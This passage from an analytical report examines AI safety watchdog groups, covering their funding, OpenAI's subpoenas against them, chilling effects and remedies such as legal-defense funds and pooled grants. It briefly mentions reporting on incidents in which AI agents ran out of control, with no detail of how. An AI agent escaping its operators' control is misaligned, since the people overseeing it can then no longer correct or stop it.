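In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (April 2026), Johnston investigated a site that had emailed Calvin for comment under the name of a reporter who seems not to exist. Detection software flagged 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely written by AI. Johnston traced business links from the site to a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, the industry super PAC. The links are circumstantial, and he wrote only that the PAC "appears" to be funding the site. He also wrote that an anonymous account had begun attacking him personally, though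 this had not stopped his reporting by then.

In September, just after the year in the table ended, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits the company to rating each new model in four areas, including loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI published no ratings with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and pointed to the tests it had published under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project answered that those tests don't assess loss of control.

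The group's subjects had changed from the restructuring to legal compliance and political money. The obvious reason is that the restructuring was finished in October 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January. Its methods may have changed too. *The OpenAI Files* had relied partly on people talking in confidence, while Johnston built the September allegation from OpenAI's own documents and the April investigation largely from website code. Sources might have stopped calling, or the best stories of 2026 might have been in public files. The group had also used public documents for its trackers well before any subpoena.

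Publicity increased. Calvin's thread got 6 million views, according to Revanur, who thinks many people in AI first heard of Encode through it. She said the episode was stressful but also felt like proof that powerful people took the group seriously. NBC News's *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reached a national audience, and the San Francisco Foundation posted an extract on its site. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology also got attention when 80,000 Hours (2025) recorded an episode on the restructuring that November, with a segment on the group's impact. By September 2026, Fortune (2026) was quoting Johnston on a different subject, the failure of US transparency laws to cover incidents in which AI agents had run out of control.

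Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told Field that the subpoenas were "a bit of a distraction technique" because reporters wrote about them instead of the public's claim on the nonprofit's assets. On her account, the recipients could speak out more than ever and still get less attention for the argument they wanted to make.

Staff numbers seem to have risen. Field called Encode a three-person nonprofit in October 2025, and its website listed ten people in 2026, though the two counts may not include the same roles. The Midas Project, where Johnston had been the only staff member, also published work by Gallagher. Neither change can safely be attributed to the subpoenas, since Encode had just won passage of a major law and funding for AI safety was growing rapidly. No public figures show whether donations jumped after October 2025.

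### Silence that leaves no record

The count of seven recipients is biased because it includes only the groups that told someone. If OpenAI also subpoenaed a group that was too frightened to say so, the count leaves out that group and whatever it stopped publishing. The recipients who did speak had some advantages. Encode had a lawyer on its staff and other lawyers working for free, and Johnston had other recipients to talk to.

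Subpoenas can also deter people who never receive one. Someone who was thinking of starting a watchdog in late 2025 may have read about the insurers and taken a job elsewhere. A former employee with a worrying document may have decided not to share it. A table comparing critics' activity before and after the subpoenas would not include either person.

Researchers have measured this kind of silence in other fields. *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. After newspapers revealed in June 2013 that the US National Security Agency was conducting mass surveillance, views that had been rising dropped by roughly a fifth or more and then kept falling. Comparison articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar drop. Reading the articles was legal throughout,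 so fear is the most likely explanation, though interest in terrorism may also have been fading.

Penney's *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017) is closer to the watchdogs' situation. He asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would react to several hypothetical events. Government surveillance and personally receiving a legal notice were among the most discouraging. People also expected to be more careful if someone else in their social network received a notice. That finding is the relevant one for would-be sources and founders, but it relies on people's predictions about themselves, and many would probably be braver or more careless in practice.

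*Defamation Law's Chilling Effect* (2004), by Chris Dent and Andrew Kenyon, compared newspapers in the United States with those in Australia, where defamation cases were much easier to win. American papers printed damaging allegations more often. The difference gives a rough idea of what Australian papers left out, though some of it may just reflect different habits of journalism.

None of these methods works well for AI watchdogs. They lack data like Wikipedia's page views, since nobody records the calls that Johnston didn't get. The one natural comparison is between the Midas Project, which was subpoenaed, and the Tech Oversight Project, which published *The OpenAI Files* with it but had not reported a subpoena by October 2025. Both groups kept criticizing OpenAI and its allies. That is mildly encouraging, but the comparison covers only two organizations, and the subpoena may also have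 affected the Tech Oversight Project, which saw what happened to its partner.

### Media Matters

Media Matters, a liberal nonprofit that monitors conservative media, fared much worse. In November 2023 it reported that X was showing big companies' ads next to pro-Nazi posts. Several advertisers left, and X sued within days, accusing Media Matters of manipulating its feed to produce the pairings. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri also opened investigations.

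Media Matters laid off about a dozen people in May 2024, and its president, Angelo Carusone, said the cause was a legal assault on multiple fronts. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the organization had run up about $15 million in legal fees, about 500 times the hypothetical $30,000 bill for the Midas Project above.

Media Matters won several important rulings, but they did not lead it to rehire the staff it had dismissed. In October 2024, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, paused an order requiring the group to give X information about its donors. In May 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order blocking the Texas investigation as probable retaliation for the group's reporting. In August 2025, a judge temporarily blocked a similar demand from the Federal Trade Commission. The group had less success against X's own lawsuit, which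 the Texas judge refused to dismiss in 2024.

Media Matters also gave sworn evidence that it had withheld speech, which the AI groups have not done. To win its case against Texas, it had to show that the investigation had harmed it, so its staff described reporting on X that they had cut back or not published. Encode and the Midas Project never had to prove such harm because OpenAI did not take them to court. The cases may appear to differ partly because only Media Matters had a reason to document the harm.

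The two cases still differ greatly. Media Matters was defending a lawsuit that could have ended in heavy damages while government officials were investigating it. The recipients of OpenAI's subpoenas could object by letter and wait. Their experience is therefore poor evidence of how an AI watchdog would hold up if a developer sued it over a report.

### Paying for a defense

The cheapest remedy is free legal help, which Encode used. It works well when a few firm letters can resolve a subpoena. Free help is harder to find for a long case, and many large law firms can't act against an AI company because they already work for it or one of its investors. Encode was also well connected. A new group with one employee and no legal contacts may not know whom to ask in the 14 days it usually has to object.

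Funders could set up a legal-defense fund and promise help before anyone needs it. If each of the seven known recipients had faced a $30,000 bill, $210,000 would have covered them all, which is less than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for SaferAI in 2025. The same amount would have covered about 1.4% of Media Matters' fees. A fund large enough for both would need to be many times larger than most watchdogs' budgets, and its money would probably come from the same few donors. Whoever ran it would also decide which critics were worth defending. A fund backed by Anthropic shareholders might be quicker to help a group OpenAI had attacked than one Anthropic had attacked, and a watchdog would have to consider that before criticizing Anthropic.

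Groups that commercial insurers refuse could try insuring each other. Reporters Shield, which an international network of investigative journalists helped launch in 2023, works this way. Newsrooms pay an annual fee and get legal help when someone sues to silence them. But pooling doesn't prevent dependence on one funder. Reporters Shield started with a promise of money from the US government's foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025.

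Such a small field would also struggle to fund a pool. Twenty watchdogs paying $5,000 a year each would raise $100,000, enough for three bills of $30,000. That would be enough if legal demands arrived at random, but OpenAI served at least seven groups in a few months over the same issue, and the pool would have covered only three. A pool would need a large reserve or an outside insurer to share the losses, and that insurer might have the same doubts as the ones Johnston approached.

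If the losing side had to pay the winner's legal fees, the cost of an unreasonable demand would fall on whoever sent it. Federal rules rarely require the sender to pay when a recipient objects successfully. A narrow California law lets people recover legal fees if they defeat certain subpoenas meant to identify an anonymous internet user. Congress or the federal courts could write a similar but broader rule for demands that seek a nonprofit's donors, confidential sources or lobbying plans.

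Under such a rule, a watchdog would still have to pay its costs upfront and hope to be reimbursed, and one with two months of cash might give in before the judge ruled. The rule would also apply to everyone, including a former employee who is suing an AI company and needs documents from a nonprofit that the company funds. The risk of having to pay the nonprofit's lawyers could deter her from seeking them. Lawmakers could limit the rule to large companies, or make the sender of a broad demand pay the recipient's reasonable costs from the start.

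## Why some watchdogs stop and others last

Legal bills or an ordinary shortage of money can close a watchdog, and some stop while they still have funds. Persistence is a watchdog's ability to keep its monitoring up to date over years, through changes of staff and funders. The organization has to survive, somebody has to keep checking what the companies do, and the records have to stay usable after the founder leaves.

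A watchdog can have one of these without the others. AI Lab Watch was not incorporated when it launched, and its monitoring ended in September 2025, but its records were still good enough for the Future of Life Institute to draw on in 2026. Another group might keep its office and tax status for years without publishing anything new. Current monitoring usually matters most to readers, because findings go out of date quickly. For example, the 2025 scorecard rates Anthropic under a policy that included a pledge to pause development, which the company has since abandoned.

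### How long the money lasts

The formula for a watchdog's runway is:

runway in months = cash ÷ monthly spending

For the Midas Project in late 2024, that was $50,000 ÷ $4,170, or about 12 months.

The estimate includes grants that had not arrived. If the $50,000 covered all of the $31,000 promised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Johnston had $19,000 in hand, enough for four and a half months. A long delay in payment could have closed the group even if no funder had turned it down.

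Hiring shortens a nonprofit's runway unless new money comes with it. If the extra $30,000 Johnston wanted for a second employee was meant to last a year, the hire would have added $2,500 to his monthly costs. Without that money, hiring would have cut his runway from 12 months to seven and a half. The extra money would have kept it at 12 months, but he would then have had to raise $80,000 instead of $50,000 to cover the following year.

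A director may also decide to stop before the money runs out. Johnston wrote that he might rather close the group than run it at its 2024 size indefinitely. He believed companies ignore a campaign until it reaches a critical mass, so a watchdog that stayed tiny might achieve very little however long it lasted.

### The end of AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman launched the site on April 30, 2024, with no funding or institution behind it, and asked readers to help him find it a home. He had wanted the project to get public attention, but a few weeks before the launch he realized that he was "not on track" for that. He went ahead "without a sharp object-level goal", largely to get feedback that would help him decide whether to keep spending most of his time on the site or mostly drop it. He said he planned to keep it up to date either way.

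Several readers urged Stein-Perlman to do more with his site. One wanted a simple version that people would share, with a link to the detailed one. He replied that the site would still get little attention even with a thousand times more than it had, and that he expected someone better placed to fill the gap soon. Another reader thought he should improve the existing site rather than wait. As Stein-Perlman predicted, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute later published ratings with more people working on them.

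A year later he announced the rebuilt scorecard in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* and introduced a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, which examined how companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. He expected to add a lot to it in June 2025 and tentatively planned to cover companies' safeguards as well. By July he was describing the second site as "mostly a reference work for AI safety professionals", a more modest aim than attracting public attention.

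Stein-Perlman's output didn't decline before he stopped. The Reletter listing shows a newsletter issue that called xAI's new safety framework "dreadful", followed in September by a final issue on the companies' policy advocacy. He then posted a notice on the homepage saying that he was no longer maintaining the site as of that month, and that he might return or hand it off to someone else.

In October Stein-Perlman published a post about how political donations can affect a person's career, and in December he published one about donations and taxes. In a later profile he described himself as "researching donation opportunities", and his 2026 profile mentions research on priorities for philanthropy. He did not explain why he stopped in the notice or in either profile. He has not reported a subpoena, and Tallinn's fund had recommended enough money to cover about three years of salary.

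He still takes an interest in watchdogs and has recommended that donors give to the Midas Project, noting its "small funding gap" and lack of industry money. He also wrote that it can't take money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which would rule out the richest source of grants in AI safety.

Other one-person projects have ended for clearer reasons. Larks, a small donor who reviewed AI safety organizations every year for six years, stopped because the work took too much time, conflicts of interest had built up, and large donors had made a small donor's advice less useful. Larks announced the decision in case somebody else wanted to take over. These reasons may not apply to Stein-Perlman, but they show that a useful public record can end without a crisis.

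### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy was a lobbying group, not a watchdog, but its closure is a useful comparison because its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published its rejection letters from funders.

The center wanted Congress to require private audits of the most advanced AI models, with a small government office that could block a release if an audit looked inadequate. Four volunteers with no political experience started the center in June 2023, and it grew to ten staff by January 2025. That spring, Green-Lowe asked the public for money and warned that the center would have to close within 30 days. By June it could no longer pay anyone.

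Green-Lowe put the center's cost at about $2 million, or roughly $83,000 a month if spread evenly over two years. At that rate, the Midas Project's $50,000 would have funded the center for less than three weeks. The center's staff used the money to hold 406 meetings with congressional offices, and persuaded three of them to accept safety-related changes to draft bills. None of the three bills passed, but that Congress passed very little legislation.

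He blamed the way AI safety funders make decisions. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants knew the scoring in advance. A program that moved people into housing could earn up to eight points for supplying the apartments it had promised and up to three for getting clients health insurance. He complained that AI safety funders had never told him how many meetings or amended bills they expected for their money. He also thought they favored research because so many of their staff came from it. By his count, the grantmaking teams at the five main institutional funders had about four research-minded people for every political advocate.

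Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave him reasons but no scores. It praised the center's policy thinking but doubted its "political aptitudes", and found its lobbying record better than expected but still too weak. It also set an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, partly because their less favorable tax treatment makes money for them scarce. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, replied that it knew of more promising policy work than its donors could fund.

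Some grantmakers defended informal judgment when Green-Lowe challenged them. One had earlier suggested measuring each project by how much it reduced the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think such estimates were too hard to get right. Another worried that published targets would encourage groups to hold pointless meetings to raise their totals. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of the meetings too.

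A scoring rubric would work less well for watchdogs than for homeless shelters. A funder that gave points for every broken promise exposed would reward weak accusations. One that counted only confirmed violations would have given the Midas Project no points for its work on GPT-5.3-Codex. Green-Lowe's case for candor from donors is more persuasive. He wrote that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected, he might have turned the job down, which would have saved them a good deal of money.

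A former employee of the center divided the blame more evenly in a postmortem. The employee had at first believed that funders simply opposed advocacy, but was partly persuaded by people who knew the funders and said the center's own failings mattered more. The center had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and its leaders disagreed about strategy. Two members of the founding team also left early, including Thomas Larsen, a co-founder well known in AI safety. Green-Lowe thought funders had read far too much into Larsen's departure.

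The postmortem also supports part of Green-Lowe's case. Its author estimated that about $20 million of the $800 million a year in AI safety money, or 2.5%, went to direct advocacy, though the true share could be from 1% to 15%. But a low share doesn't show that funders reject advocacy on principle. According to the postmortem, Open Philanthropy made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group. Tallinn's fund had backed the center more than once, and in 2025 it backed Encode, another 501(c)(4).

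The most likely explanation is that funders wanted unusually strong evidence before they would pay for lobbying, and that the center's turnover and lack of enacted laws made it fall short of that standard. But the center had finished building its team only in January, so it had little chance to show by spring what that team could do.

### The groups that grew

Encode was further along by then and had already moved from student volunteers to coalitions. It had also survived Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, an ambitious AI safety bill it had co-sponsored. Revanur told Qureshi that the failed campaign made SB 53 possible a year later. She describes Encode's approach as trying many things, often without knowing which will work.

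Working in state capitals helped too. A state legislature can pass a law within a single funding cycle, which gives a group a concrete result to cite in its next application. The Center for AI Policy had chosen Congress because federal laws last longer and can override state ones. That was a reasonable view of where power lies, but the choice committed a young organization to work that might not produce results before its money ran out.

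Encode and the Midas Project both appear to have added staff since October 2025. Johnston said in late 2024 that without signs of impact he would consider closing the Midas Project or changing its direction. *The OpenAI Files* came out about six months later and gave him much stronger evidence of impact to show donors.

The main sign of SaferAI's growth is its larger recommended grant from Tallinn's fund. Stelling and five colleagues, all on SaferAI's staff, wrote its study of twelve safety frameworks, so if one left, the others would still understand the criteria.

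Some of the three groups' growth may simply reflect the general increase in money for AI safety.

### Comparing the five groups

| | Funder concentration | Dependence on one person | Legal pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | High in 2024, when one grant may have been 62% of its resources; current share unknown | Very high until at least October 2025, lower since | Subpoenas to the group and its founder | Active, with more staff |
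| AI Lab Watch | Probably very high in 2025, with one known funder | Total | None reported | No upkeep since September 2025 |
| SaferAI | Unclear, since it does not publish a full list of funders | Moderate | None reported | Active |
| Encode | Moderate, with seven institutions named but no amounts | Moderate, with two co-executive directors | Subpoenas to the group and its general counsel | Active, with more staff |
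| Center for AI Policy | High, with a few large AI safety donors | Moderate in daily work, but a co-founder's exit may have cost it funding | None reported | Closed in 2025 |

Both groups that OpenAI subpoenaed are still working, while neither of the two that stopped has reported a subpoena. This does not show that subpoenas are harmless. The Center for AI Policy closed before OpenAI's first known attempt to serve a nonprofit, so its closure is not evidence of the subpoenas' effect. Of the four remaining groups, only AI Lab Watch stopped. If chance alone had decided which of the four stopped, there would have been a 50% chance of it being a group without a subpoena.

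Funder concentration explains the center's closure well. The center needed a lot of money every month, and the few institutions that could supply it had talked to one another and reached similar conclusions. But funder concentration doesn't explain why AI Lab Watch stopped, since a large grant was recommended for it that same year. The choice of funder also doesn't distinguish the groups that lasted from those that didn't, because Tallinn's fund supported all five.

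AI Lab Watch stopped completely because it depended on one person, Stein-Perlman, but that dependence does not explain why he left. The Midas Project depended just as heavily on Johnston for more than a year, and continued because he stayed. A second employee might have kept AI Lab Watch's scorecard current without Stein-Perlman, even if they had not persuaded him to stay.

Five cases can't support a much stronger conclusion than this. They differ in size, country, purpose and luck, and they are not a random sample. The center is on the list because its closure was public and bitter. There may be several watchdogs that closed after six months without an announcement, and they would not be on anyone's list.

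### Remedies for unstable funding

Multi-year grants are the most obvious remedy. A three-year commitment would have spared the Center for AI Policy its 30-day appeal, but it would also have tied donors to an organization that, by a former employee's account, had hired badly and lacked a clear direction. A funder can reduce that risk by instead promising any group it drops a final grant covering six more months. This would have cost about $25,000 for the Midas Project and $500,000 for the center, based on their earlier rates of spending. The money would give a group time to find other donors or close in an orderly way.

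Small donors can support a small watchdog but not a large one. Two hundred people giving $50 a month would cover a $120,000 salary. The center spent an average of $1 million a year, which would have required nearly 1,700 such donors, but its weekly newsletter had only a little over 2,000 subscribers.

Larks raised an objection to small gifts in general. If a large donor would have filled a group's budget anyway, a small gift only saves that donor money. That is a good reason not to give if the only aim is to increase the group's total income. But a watchdog that gets the same income from more people depends less on any one of them, which has some value in itself. The objection is also weaker for a group that large donors are reluctant to fund.

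A pooled fund takes money from many donors and lets a manager choose the grantees. If the manager doesn't tell a watchdog whose money it received, the watchdog can't adjust its reports to please that person. The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't offer this protection, since it is widely known that the money is Jaan Tallinn's.

When a watchdog doesn't know who its donors are, it can't tell readers about its ties to them. A pooled fund could solve this by publishing what percentage of its money comes from people with large stakes in each developer. A pool also gives a few managers a great deal of influence, which is a harder problem, because when they refuse an applicant, they refuse on behalf of every donor.

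Pooled funding can be unstable too. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which turned down the Center for AI Policy in 2024, score applications from -5 to +5 and approve those whose average clears a threshold. The threshold once varied between 2.0 and 2.5 but later rose to 2.9. A watchdog that consistently scored 2.7 would have won a grant under the old thresholds and lost it under the new one. A fund that wants its grantees to last could set a lower threshold for renewals than for first applications, or at least warn grantees before raising it.

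A permanent host might help a scorecard more than a larger grant would. The Future of Life Institute's index doesn't end when one grader leaves, and the institute can get answers that a lone researcher might not. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part in the index's survey for the first time. The institute was still updating its advice to each company in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and it urged Anthropic to replace qualitative risk thresholds with quantitative ones.

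A host can lend a new project its accountants, lawyers and tax-exempt status. Johnston spent months without that status. But a host's interests may conflict with the watchdog's. A university may take research money from the companies a watchdog wants to criticize, and its lawyers may be more cautious than a founder with little to lose. A campaigning nonprofit might block a report for political reasons. The watchdog would need a written agreement that it controls its findings and can take its data and name if it leaves.

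The cheapest remedy is to plan for somebody else to take over the records. Stein-Perlman's scorecard would be much easier to take over than a bare table of percentages because it gives the evidence behind each score. A third party saved a copy of AI Lab Watch in July 2025, but such a copy may miss the linked evidence, and it gives nobody the right to continue the project under the same name. A watchdog could prepare by publishing dated snapshots with sources and scoring rules, and by naming a successor who has agreed to keep the site online.

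Lightcone, which designed the 2025 scorecard, made a similar promise about its own site, LessWrong. It told donors that it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026, but would make sure the site's content ended up somewhere suitable. Such a promise preserves an archive, but adding to it still requires funding.

Some records should not pass to a successor automatically. Besides its public trackers, The Midas Project has records of confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. They confided in Johnston, and a new owner might have different funders, weaker security or a friend at the company. Johnston would need their permission before handing over anything that could identify them, and would have to destroy or lock away whatever they didn't agree to share.
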